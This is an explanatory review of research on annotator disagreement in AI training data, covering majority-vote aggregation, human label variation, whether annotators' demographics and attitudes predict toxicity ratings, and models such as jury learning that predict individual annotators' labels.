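# Annotator Identity and Disagreement in AI Training Data

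## The case that labels depend on who gives them

Annotators, or raters, label the examples that developers use to train and test AI systems. They mark comments as offensive or harmless, name the objects in photographs, and pick the better of two chatbot answers. Developers usually collect several labels for each example, reduce them to one, and treat that one as the correct answer, or "ground truth." Since the 2010s, some researchers in AI ethics and language technology have argued that many tasks have no single correct answer, that a label depends partly on who gives it, and that reducing several labels to one destroys information.

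### How a labelled dataset is made

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into four stages, drawing on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers who had worked on annotation projects. In the first stage, a team designs the task by selecting the data, wording the question, writing guidelines and deciding how much text counts as one item. These choices can change the result. One interviewee's team, which coded trial transcripts for gender stereotyping, enlarged the unit of text so that its coders would agree more often. As a result, a remark that came up three times in an exchange was counted only once.

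Next the team recruits annotators, often through a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anonymous workers complete small tasks for a fee. It then checks quality, most often by measuring how much the annotators agree. Finally it decides which labels to keep and in what form to release them. Most teams aggregate, combining several annotators' labels for one example into one, usually by majority vote or averaging.

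Suppose a developer asks five people whether the comment "Calm down, sweetheart, the adults are talking" is offensive. Three say no and two say yes. A majority vote labels the comment "not offensive", the same label it would get if all five had found it harmless. The label doesn't show how many people disagreed or who they were, so later users of the dataset cannot tell whether the same two people also objected to similar comments.

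A majority label also depends partly on which annotators happen to be recruited. If 40 per cent of all possible annotators find a comment offensive, a random panel of five will return a majority for "offensive" about 32 per cent of the time. A random panel of a thousand would give a more consistent result, but the majority would almost never be "offensive", so the label would leave out the view of the 40 per cent. The alternative is to keep annotator-level labels, which record each person's answer separately.

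### From noise to human label variation

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, used examples from medical text to argue that annotators can disagree because a sentence is unclear. Dataset builders had long blamed split votes on badly defined tasks or badly trained annotators. Aroyo and Welty asked workers which relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. Everyone agreed on a sentence saying that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus. They split on a sentence saying that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus, because it only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. The amount of disagreement measured how clearly each sentence expressed a relation.

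They turned this into a score by dividing the number of votes for each answer by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. (This is the cosine of the angle between the full set of votes and a unanimous vote for that answer.) The comment above would score 3/√13, or 0.83, for "not offensive" and 2/√13, or 0.55, for "offensive". If the vote were unanimous, the chosen answer would score 1 and the other 0. A developer can train on these numbers instead of a yes or no and give unclear examples less weight. In the researchers' experiments, the pattern of votes stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence, far more than most datasets use.

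Aroyo and Welty treated some disagreement as a sign of poor work. They classed workers as low quality if they regularly departed from the crowd and agreed with no one else, and reported that such measures were more than 90 per cent effective at finding poor workers. Under this rule, the only member of a small community in a pool of annotators could look exactly like a careless worker. Their broader thesis, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, goes well beyond their evidence. Their experiments show that some sentences are unclear, and they trace the disagreement mostly to the text. Their closest evidence for an effect of annotators' background concerns expertise. Because medical specialists already knew a causal relation to be true, they marked it in a sentence that did not state it.

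In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation", which many researchers now use for legitimate differences between annotators' labels, as opposed to mistakes such as lapses of attention. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold, whereas several answers may be acceptable. The term covers earlier findings, including a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski of a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Plank credits that study with finding plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of the data. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which summarises this line of work, collecting more ratings did not remove the disagreement. Plank urged researchers to release annotator-level labels, and conceded that separating errors from legitimate variation remained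 an open problem.

### The argument from identity and working conditions

In *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), Denton, Díaz and colleagues shifted attention from the text to the annotator. The paper is a short survey of other researchers' studies and contains no new experiment, so the strength of its argument depends on the work it cites.

Annotation platforms treat workers as interchangeable. People who commission a task usually select workers by past accuracy and seldom record anything about their background. Denton and colleagues object that this ignores annotator positionality, meaning how an annotator's social identity and experience shape their understanding of what they label. If a dataset records opinions about hate speech, the opinions of whoever took the job shape the system without anyone noticing.

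Denton and colleagues argue that lived experience can be a form of expertise, as clinical experience is for someone who labels medical scans. Women experience more sexual harassment online than men, and among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to identify it as abuse. In a Chicago study of Twitter images posted by gang-involved young people, annotators with ties to the community labeled the images differently from social work graduate students who had trained for the task. But Denton and colleagues warn that relevant experience does not always follow demographic lines. One of their examples is a hate speech study that recruited feminist and antiracist activists for their knowledge and activism.

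The make-up of the annotator pool matters for the same reason. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) report in *CrowdWorkSheets* that women made up over 60 per cent of crowdworkers in the United States, while men predominated in most other countries. The mix of men and women a developer recruits therefore depends on the country.

The last part of the argument concerns pay and power rather than identity. In a 2015 survey that Denton and colleagues cite, 94 per cent of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, and workers did 18 minutes of unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every paid hour. In studies from before 2022, median earnings were roughly $2 an hour. These workers have reason to guess what answer the client wants and give it. Some of the agreement in crowdsourced data may therefore reflect caution about pay, and workers' opinions may differ more than their labels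 suggest.

Denton and colleagues made recommendations for each stage of building a dataset. A year later, several of the same researchers turned them into CrowdWorkSheets, a set of questions whose answers developers publish with the data.

| Stage | Advice from Denton and colleagues | A question from CrowdWorkSheets |
|---|---|---|
| Task wording | Decide whether to rely on annotators' own judgement; write clear instructions | Which aspects of the task are subjective? |
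| Recruitment | Consider which communities the resulting system will affect most | Should some perspectives have priority, and how did you seek them out? |
| Platform | Compare pay standards; give annotators a way to send feedback | How much did you pay? |
| Analysis | Look for systematic disagreement between social groups | Did you examine the sources of disagreement? |
| Release | Consider publishing individual labels beside the aggregate | Can annotators withdraw their data later? |

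*CrowdWorkSheets* gives a worked example in which imaginary developers want toxicity labels for 20,000 tweets. They recruit people with direct experience of online harassment and turn away anyone who fails to mark as toxic several tweets that the developers agreed were "unambiguously toxic". Both steps favour some judgements over others. Documenting these steps lets readers object to them, but the developers still need to justify their choice.

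### Error, vague instructions and fixed policies

The main reply to all this is that a split vote has many possible causes, and most of them have nothing to do with perspective. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five. Applied to the "sweetheart" comment, they would run as follows:

- Error: a tired annotator clicked the wrong button.
- Ambiguity: the instructions never said whether condescension counts as offensive.
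- Impossibility: the comment came without the surrounding conversation, which might show two friends joking.
- Subjectivity: the annotators read the comment in the same way and judged it by different values.
- Identity: the wrong kind of annotator did the work, for instance an AI model where the developer wanted human preferences.

(This last use of "identity" is narrower than positionality.) Better instructions would resolve the ambiguity but wouldn't supply the missing context. Managers often miss these distinctions. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers treated all low-agreement work as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although so much disagreement more likely meant that the task was faulty.

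Asking annotators the same question again can help separate error from conviction. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of over 120 works, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. That is enough to produce many 3 to 2 splits without any stable difference between people. Yet researchers rarely run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-technology research.

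How to treat disagreement also depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys what annotators believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A sociologist studying views of hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. In the company's case, an annotator who departs from the policy has made a mistake.

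Researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Another received detailed guidelines and answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered that same question with only a short definition. Average agreement was 73.9 per cent with the personal question, 93.7 per cent with the guidelines and 72.5 per cent with the definition alone.

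The raw percentages overstate agreement in the groups without guidelines. Most votes fell on one label, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67 per cent in the personal-question group. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20 for the personal question, 0.78 for the guidelines and 0.15 for the definition. The definition of hate speech did not help people apply a common standard, but the detailed guidelines helped a great deal.

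High agreement does not show that the rules were good. Aroyo and Welty had complained that precise guidelines force annotators into choices they may not believe in. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a research team that pursued agreement so intently in classifying television violence that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A company that got such a result while enforcing its own policy would need to rewrite the policy, while a researcher who wanted to know what viewers regard as violent would have no usable data.

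Denton and colleagues had already granted much of this. They accept that some questions have a correct answer, such as whether an image contains a face, and they ask for clear instructions so that workers do not lose pay over misunderstandings. They also say that a developer may want annotators to set lived experience aside when a dataset is meant to capture a platform's policies. But they have no method for telling a mistake from a point of view. Röttger and colleagues concede that guidelines always leave gaps that annotators fill with personal judgement, and that someone must choose which belief the guidelines encode. They recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work. The two positions are therefore compatible, as long as the developer states which kind of dataset they are building.

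### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly ask whether disagreement is noise or signal in particular tasks rather than in general. Kraus and Kroll sort tasks by how much they draw on personal belief. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so a dissenting label is an error. Identifying sexist language requires annotators to consult their own experience, so researchers should expect answers to vary, though some of the variation is still noise. Xu and Jurgens conclude that the effects of social identity also depend on the task, and *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) notes that nobody has linked demographic factors to variation in how annotators judge the connection between adjoining sentences.

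The critique of ground truth has widened beyond social questions. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth through their choices of instruments, categories and labellers. In one of their examples, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74 per cent accuracy, while a new model reached 92 per cent with the same pixels regrouped into five types. Which set of labels is right depends on the map's purpose.

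In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and restated the ethical case against majority voting in much stronger terms, as the silencing of minorities. Their review is thematic, so it cannot establish how large the effect is. Their account of how annotation work is changing is more useful. Developers increasingly have an AI model propose labels and ask people to check them, and workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion. Disagreement can then disappear before the labels are aggregated, and keeping each annotator's labels will not recover it. They also find that developers often use documentation schemes such as CrowdWorkSheets more for internal convenience than to disclose harms.

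Munir and colleagues reject age, gender and race as stand-ins for experience, a criticism now made as often within the movement as outside it. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) warns that treating positionality as a fixed demographic attribute risks reducing people to categories and hides which parts of an identity matter for a given judgement. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) used a language model to draw out annotators' lived experience in a preliminary experiment. Their labels became more varied and more sensitive to harm, and annotators not screened for relevant experience cited lived experience in their reasons far more than before. If the result holds up, the same person may label differently depending on what the task brings to mind. But the study acknowledges that the model's wording may have steered the annotators.

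### Four separate claims

Writers on this subject make four claims that need different evidence, and a person can accept some while rejecting others. Writers often move between the claims as if each implied the next.

1. **Annotators differ systematically.** This is true if the people who objected to the "sweetheart" comment would object again next month, and to similar comments. Random slips would not repeat in this way.
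2. **Social identity explains the differences.** Annotators could differ in stable ways because of temperament or moral outlook, with gender, race and age explaining little. Even a real average difference between groups does not reveal how any one member will label.
3. **Disagreement is information.** The typhus sentence shows that this can hold without any appeal to identity, since a split vote may reveal that a text is unclear. The test is whether keeping the split helps someone predict or evaluate something that the majority label does not.
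4. **Certain people's labels ought to count for more.** This is a claim about value. Evidence can show that some annotators recognise harassment more reliably, if there is an independent way to check. It cannot show that the targets of an insult should have more say than bystanders over whether a platform removes it, or whose preferences should shape a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer.

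## Do different groups of annotators label differently?

Researchers usually find that groups of annotators differ somewhat, on average, in how they rate offensive language. But these differences are small compared with the variation within each group, and they change from one dataset to another. Annotators' attitudes often predict their ratings better than their race or gender does. Most of this research deals with hate speech, toxicity and chatbot safety, so it is a poor guide to other tasks.

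### Attitudes, race and toxic posts

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, including one whose writer disliked Black doctors. Five were in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swear words that did not refer to any social group. Annotators rated how offensive and how racist each post was, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then answered questions about seven attitudes and gave their race, gender and politics. The questions about racist beliefs came from an established scale that measures, for example, how strongly people agree that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem.

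The table shows how some of these traits related to offensiveness ratings of the anti-Black posts.

| Annotator trait | Reported effect | Share of variation in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for free offensive speech | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Gender (women higher) | d = 0.32 | about 2% |
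| Race (Black annotators higher) | d = 0.30 | about 1% |

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The last column converts both to the share of the variation in annotators' average ratings that is associated with each trait. These shares overlap, so they can't be added. The figure for race is low partly because only 13 per cent of the annotators were Black; with equal numbers of Black and White annotators, it would be about 2 per cent. Both groups found the posts offensive, with average ratings of 3.85 from Black annotators and 3.59 from White annotators.

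The result for racist beliefs is partly due to the questions themselves, because one of the five posts played down anti-Black racism, and people who think discrimination is over are unlikely to take offence at a post that roughly states their own opinion. The attitudes are also hard to separate, since scores for racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics and −0.71 with the belief that hate speech does harm.

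White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE (d = 0.14), although Sap and colleagues had expected White annotators to find it more offensive. With only about 80 Black annotators, the study could have missed a small difference. Racist beliefs correlated slightly with rating AAE as racist (0.09) but not significantly with rating it as offensive. Attachment to traditional values best predicted how annotators rated swearing (0.25). The content of the posts mattered far more than any of these traits, with anti-Black posts scoring 2.4 to 3.6 standard deviations higher than the others.

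The second study was closer to ordinary dataset building, with six ratings collected for each of 571 posts from a pool of 173 annotators. Annotators with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, and conservatives rated posts in AAE as more offensive and more racist. Annotators' race and gender were not significantly associated with their ratings of any type of post. This study had fewer annotators than the first and measured each attitude with a single question, so it was less able to detect modest effects.

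Sap and colleagues also compared the second study's ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used service that automatically rates the toxicity of comments. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and it is one of 80 comparisons in what the researchers call a pilot study. They suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as annotators with racist beliefs do. Correlations cannot show this, because they measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how high the scores are. Perspective API closes after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers will soon be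 unable to repeat the test on the live service.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) also found a link between annotators' attitudes and their labels. Novice annotators who saw a social group as competent labelled more of the posts mentioning that group as hate speech.

Belonging to the targeted group has a less consistent effect. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports a mild tendency, with exceptions, for annotators to rate hate against their own group more severely than other annotators do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), Asian annotators gave content about Asian people higher toxicity ratings than outsiders did, but Black annotators, LGBTQ+ annotators and women gave content about their own groups lower ratings than outsiders did. A developer who recruited members of a targeted group to catch more abuse could therefore end up with fewer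 toxic labels.

### Who agrees with the majority label

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) examined which annotators' judgements majority voting preserves. They used eight yes-or-no tasks from three datasets, covering hate speech, positive or negative sentiment, and six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise). They measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Fleiss' kappa does but compares only two sets of labels.

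Suppose an annotator and the majority each mark 20 out of 100 comments as offensive, and both mark 10 of the same comments. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither marked, so they agree on 80 per cent. If both had picked their 20 at random, they would agree on about 68 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Their agreement is 12 points above chance out of a possible 32, so kappa is about 0.38.

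For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label, while the majority label for joy represented most annotators about equally well. More than 450 of the 1,481 sentiment annotators also had very low agreement with the majority. Some of the low scores may come from kappa itself. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) notes that kappa is sensitive to unbalanced labels. Disgust was one of 28 emotions in the dataset, so annotators probably chose it rarely. If an annotator and the majority each label four out of 100 comments as disgusted, and only one comment is in both sets, they agree on 94 per cent of the comments but kappa is only 0.22.

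Only the sentiment dataset recorded who the annotators were. White annotators' agreement with the majority had an average kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The gap is roughly a fifth of the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55 per cent of the time.

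Neither gender nor politics made a significant difference, although the gap between moderates (0.42) and liberals (0.38) was nearly as large as the racial gap. The significance test for race also needs checking, because its reported degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 annotators, but the dataset had 1,481.

Prabhakaran and colleagues could make the racial comparison only because the released dataset included each annotator's labels and background. They distinguish four levels of release, shown here for the "sweetheart" comment that split five annotators three to two.

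| What developers release | What users see | What users can study |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate label | "Not offensive" | Only the final answer |
| Distribution of labels | 60% "not offensive", 40% "offensive" | Which comments divide people |
| Anonymous annotator-level labels | Annotators 2 and 5 said "offensive" | Whether the same people dissent repeatedly |
| Annotator-level labels with background | The same, with details such as gender, age, values or experience | Whether dissent follows group lines |

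They recommend that developers release annotator-level labels, preferably anonymously, and let users decide how to combine them. They also ask for annotators' social and demographic information where developers can share it responsibly, and for a record of how developers recruited annotators and assigned their work.

### Agreement inside and outside a group

Agreement with the majority is an awkward measure of whether a group has a distinct view, because a large group helps to determine the majority. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) instead compares agreement within a group to agreement between its members and outsiders. It measures agreement within the group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It measures agreement with outsiders with a similar calculation, using pairs of one member and one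 outsider. Dividing the first measure by the second gives a "group association index", which is above 1 when members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

The researchers use a permutation test to check whether an index could be due to chance. They leave everyone's ratings unchanged but shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, so that the group labeled "White men", for example, becomes a random set of people. They recalculate the index after each of many shuffles and count how often it is as extreme as the real one. Because each person's ratings stay together, the test doesn't treat hundreds of ratings from one unusual annotator as independent observations.

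They first applied this method to 350 chatbot conversations that 104 Americans had all judged for safety. Neither age nor gender mattered alone, but combinations of race and gender did. White men had an index of 1.26 and chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women had an index of 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Each of these groups had only nine members. The result for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, but the one for Asian women did not.

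In the other dataset, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media comments. Region mattered more here. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe. It reached 2.23 among people over 50 in the Chinese cultural sphere. They agreed little with one another (0.14), but their index was high because they agreed even less with everyone else (0.06).

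In the main results for both datasets, no group's internal agreement exceeded 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A group can therefore differ from other groups while its members disagree about most of what they rate, and predicting one member's label from the group's average would be an ecological fallacy. Some of the disagreement may also come from non-attitudes, which are answers given by people with no real opinion. Like Plank, the researchers do not resolve how to tell disagreement worth keeping from poor work.

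### What changes when each annotator has a baseline

Some people rate almost everything as offensive and others almost nothing. If a group happens to include a few severe raters, it can look severe as a whole, and the more comments they rate, the stronger the evidence appears. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, addressed this in a reanalysis of four datasets of harmful language. In simplified form, their model treats a rating as a sum:

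rating = overall average + effects of traits and text + annotator's baseline + comment's baseline + leftover variation

The annotator's baseline accounts for how harshly a person rates in general, and the comment's baseline accounts for a comment being offensive to nearly everyone. A trait then counts only if its effect appears across enough different people.

The effect is clearest in POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 Americans gave 13,036 offensiveness ratings, about 50 each. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) reported significant effects of race and age in these ratings, using a model with a baseline for each comment but not for each annotator. In that model, Black annotators rated the same comment 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators on a five-point scale. When Maurer and colleagues added annotator baselines, the estimate was 0.19, but its standard error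 rose from 0.04 to 0.16 and it was no longer significant (p = 0.24). Every other significant demographic effect also lost significance. The ratings come from too few people to tell whether Black and Asian annotators rate comments the same or differ by as much as half a point.

In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues tested hundreds of possible effects in each dataset, including those of text features and of combinations of text and annotator features. Their method pulls weak or uncertain estimates strongly towards zero, so it can miss small real effects. In POPQUORN and in a hate speech dataset, no annotator trait had a reliable effect alone, but some combinations did. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised ratings more among older annotators than among younger ones. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher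 ratings than younger liberals.

Hindu annotators appeared to rate comments with slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters as less hateful because they happened to receive more of these comments, which they tended to rate as harmless. A developer who mistook this sampling accident for a cultural difference would build it into a model.

The results were different for the ratings from 21 countries. The researchers split the annotators at random into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. In both halves, annotators' ratings were related to how much importance they placed on protecting others from harm. The analysis also suggested that women gave higher ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution, although gender alone had no reliable effect.

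About half of the effects appeared in both halves. Some of the others may be real but too weak to pass the threshold twice. Even so, a developer who hires a second set of annotators with the same mix of backgrounds should not expect all the same patterns.

Only two annotator characteristics had reliable effects in all three samples from Kumar and colleagues' large toxicity dataset: whether the annotator was content to see the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. Maurer and colleagues classify these as attitudes towards a particular item. Both are so similar to the toxicity rating itself that they do little to explain it.

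Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos find more evidence for demographic effects. They measure polarization, or how far the ratings of a comment form separate clusters. They then test whether splitting annotators by a trait accounts for the clusters better than splitting them at random. Gender was significant in three of their four datasets and ethnicity in three, though not in the data from Sap and colleagues. The direction of the effect varied, with Black annotators more united than random groups in two datasets and more divided in a third.

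These results may be compatible with those of Maurer and colleagues, because a trait can affect ratings without changing their average. If women rate one comment higher than men do and the next comment lower, the two differences cancel out in the dataset's average, even though gender explains the split on both comments. However, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's test may overstate how certain the group effects are, because it draws new random groups for each comment. The permutation test in *GRASP* keeps each annotator's ratings together.

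### Cause and correctness

Race, gender and political outlook were not randomly assigned in these studies, so the results show only associations. A gap between Black and White annotators could reflect experience of racism, but it could also reflect differences in age, region, or who in each group signs up for such work. Sap and colleagues varied the wording of their recruitment notice, stressing free speech in some rounds and hate speech in others, which may have attracted people with strong views on either topic. Their annotators answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so the rating could have influenced their answers.

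Researchers can test what causes differences in labels by changing something they control. Sap and colleagues suggest reminding annotators that African American English (AAE) is not inherently toxic. If a random half of the annotators received that reminder and rated AAE posts as less toxic than the other half did, the reminder would be the cause.

Comparing ratings between groups cannot establish which group is correct, because the ratings would be the same either way, but the terms used to describe disagreements sometimes imply an answer. *ModelCitizens* uses "missed harm" for content that members of the targeted group consider harmful but outsiders do not, and "amplified harm" for content that outsiders consider harmful but members consider benign. Both terms treat the members' judgement as the standard, which may be reasonable for a platform that wants to protect those members.

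## Models that predict individual annotators

If a dataset keeps each annotator's labels, developers can train a model to predict how each annotator would label a new text. These models usually predict people's labels better than a model trained on majority labels. Most of the improvement comes from learning how particular people rate. Race, gender, age and other demographic traits add much less, and researchers disagree about whether they add anything once a model has seen examples of a person's own labels.

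### A separate output for each annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) starts from the problem that majority labels can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. If different panels label two posts containing the same insulting phrase, one panel may vote "hate speech" and the other "not hate speech". A model trained on the majority labels then learns from contradictory examples.

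The researchers instead trained one model on each annotator's individual labels. A language model called BERT, shared across all annotators, turns each post into a list of numbers. A small output layer for each annotator then uses those numbers to predict that person's label. If the developer needs a single answer, the model takes a majority vote of the predicted labels.

The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled as hateful or not by about three of 18 annotators. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well the models predicted the majority label. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model finds. The new model scored 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. The new model scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms. About 59 per cent of the posts it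 flagged were hateful, compared with 50 per cent for the majority-label model, but it found only 60 per cent of the hateful posts, compared with 69 per cent.

The new model did better on two of six emotion-labelling tasks, and on four after the researchers removed annotators with few labels. Most of the differences were within the normal variation between training runs.

The predicted labels also show how much people are likely to disagree. The researchers measured this by multiplying the two vote shares, so the three-to-two split on the "sweetheart" comment gives 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. This measure matched real disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's confidence, so a platform could use it to choose which posts to send to human moderators. But a simpler model trained only to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, and it needs data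 only on how the votes split, not on who cast them.

The experiment used anonymous annotator IDs and no demographic information, so it cannot show whether social identity explains the differences. The method also needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, while crowdworkers often label about 20.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed letting developers choose whose predicted labels decide a case. Its data came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 17,280 people in the United States. The dataset contains 107,620 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, each with five ratings on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most participants rated about 20 comments. Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+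 people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

The jury learning model predicts a rating from three kinds of embedding, which are lists of numbers that a model learns during training:

- The text embedding represents the comment, so the model can compare it with comments it has already seen.
- The group embeddings represent traits such as gender, race, age and politics. The model learns them from everyone who shares a trait, which helps when each person has given few ratings.
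- The annotator embedding belongs to one person and represents how they differ from other members of their groups.

A neural network combines the three and predicts the person's rating. Film recommendation systems work similarly, but they can usually use other people's ratings of the same film. Here the comment is new, so the model's only information about it is its text.

The developer then defines the seats on a jury, typically 12. Each seat can be for someone with certain traits, such as a conservative woman, or for a particular annotator. The software randomly picks annotators who match the seats, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predictions. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict, which limits the influence of a few unusual juries. The jurors never see the comment or discuss it. Developers can vary the seats by topic,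 for example by adding women when a comment mentions #MeToo.

The software can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose members of group X would give a comment an average rating of 0.7, members of group Y would give it 1.5, and the platform treats an average above 1 as toxic. With eight X seats and four Y seats, the average is (8 × 0.7 + 4 × 1.5) / 12, or 0.97, so the comment is not toxic. Changing one seat from X to Y raises the average to 1.03, so the comment is toxic.

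With more groups, there may be many ways to reverse a verdict. The software selects the one with the smallest sum of squared changes in seat numbers, which tends to spread the change across groups. For example, moving one seat each from groups X and Z to Y gives a sum of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, while moving two seats from X to Y gives 4 + 4 = 8.

On comments it had not seen, jury learning predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. The improvement was largest for groups that the standard classifier predicted badly. Jury learning reduced the average error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

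Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries for a hypothetical platform. The 16 moderators whose juries they could analyse chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset would supply. On average, their juries reversed 13.6 per cent of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators more than usual. The 13.6 per cent reflects both the moderators' choices and the use of a different model. The researchers could have separated these effects by comparing the moderators' juries with one that had the same make-up as the dataset.

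Gordon and colleagues raise several concerns about their own method. Whoever picks the jury could leave out an affected group, and a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. A platform could also blame the jury for unpopular decisions and avoid taking a position. They recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries, and they hold platforms responsible for the results. Privacy is also a concern, because a diverse jury may require records of sensitive traits, such as sexual orientation, that someone could steal or link to a named person.

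### Group traits or individual habits

Jury learning selects people largely by demographic traits, but its results do not show how much those traits matter. The table gives the average error of each version Gordon and colleagues tested.

| | Without group traits | With group traits |
|---|---|---|
| **Without annotator IDs** | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| **With annotator IDs** | Not tested | 0.61 |

The comparison lacks a version that uses annotator IDs alone. If that version's error were also 0.61, group traits would add nothing once the model had the annotator's ID, whereas an error of 0.70 would mean they add a good deal. The fall in error from 0.90 to 0.81 also has more than one possible cause, because the first model learned from aggregated labels and the second from individual ones.

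In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group traits improve a model that already accounts for each individual annotator. They took 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the same dataset and converted each rating to "toxic" or "not toxic". They started with the model that has a separate output for each annotator and added a layer for each group, so that all women, for example, shared one. Extra layers can improve a model even if the groups are meaningless, so they also trained a version with people randomly shuffled among groups of the same size.

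On women's labels, the model scored an F1 of 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. The researchers found no significant differences for any group they tested by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. They did not test race, politics or combinations of traits. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) add that about 20 ratings per person are too few to train a separate output for each annotator.

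A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), avoided that problem. The researchers trained the language model Llama 3 on five tasks: rating intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the annotator's ID, a short description of the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or both.

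When the same annotators appeared in training and testing, the descriptions improved predictions somewhat, but IDs improved them far more, and using both was no better than using IDs alone. Neither helped with new annotators. IDs could not have helped there, because an ID that the model has never seen carries no information. But the descriptions should have helped if the model had learned how women or older people tend to rate.

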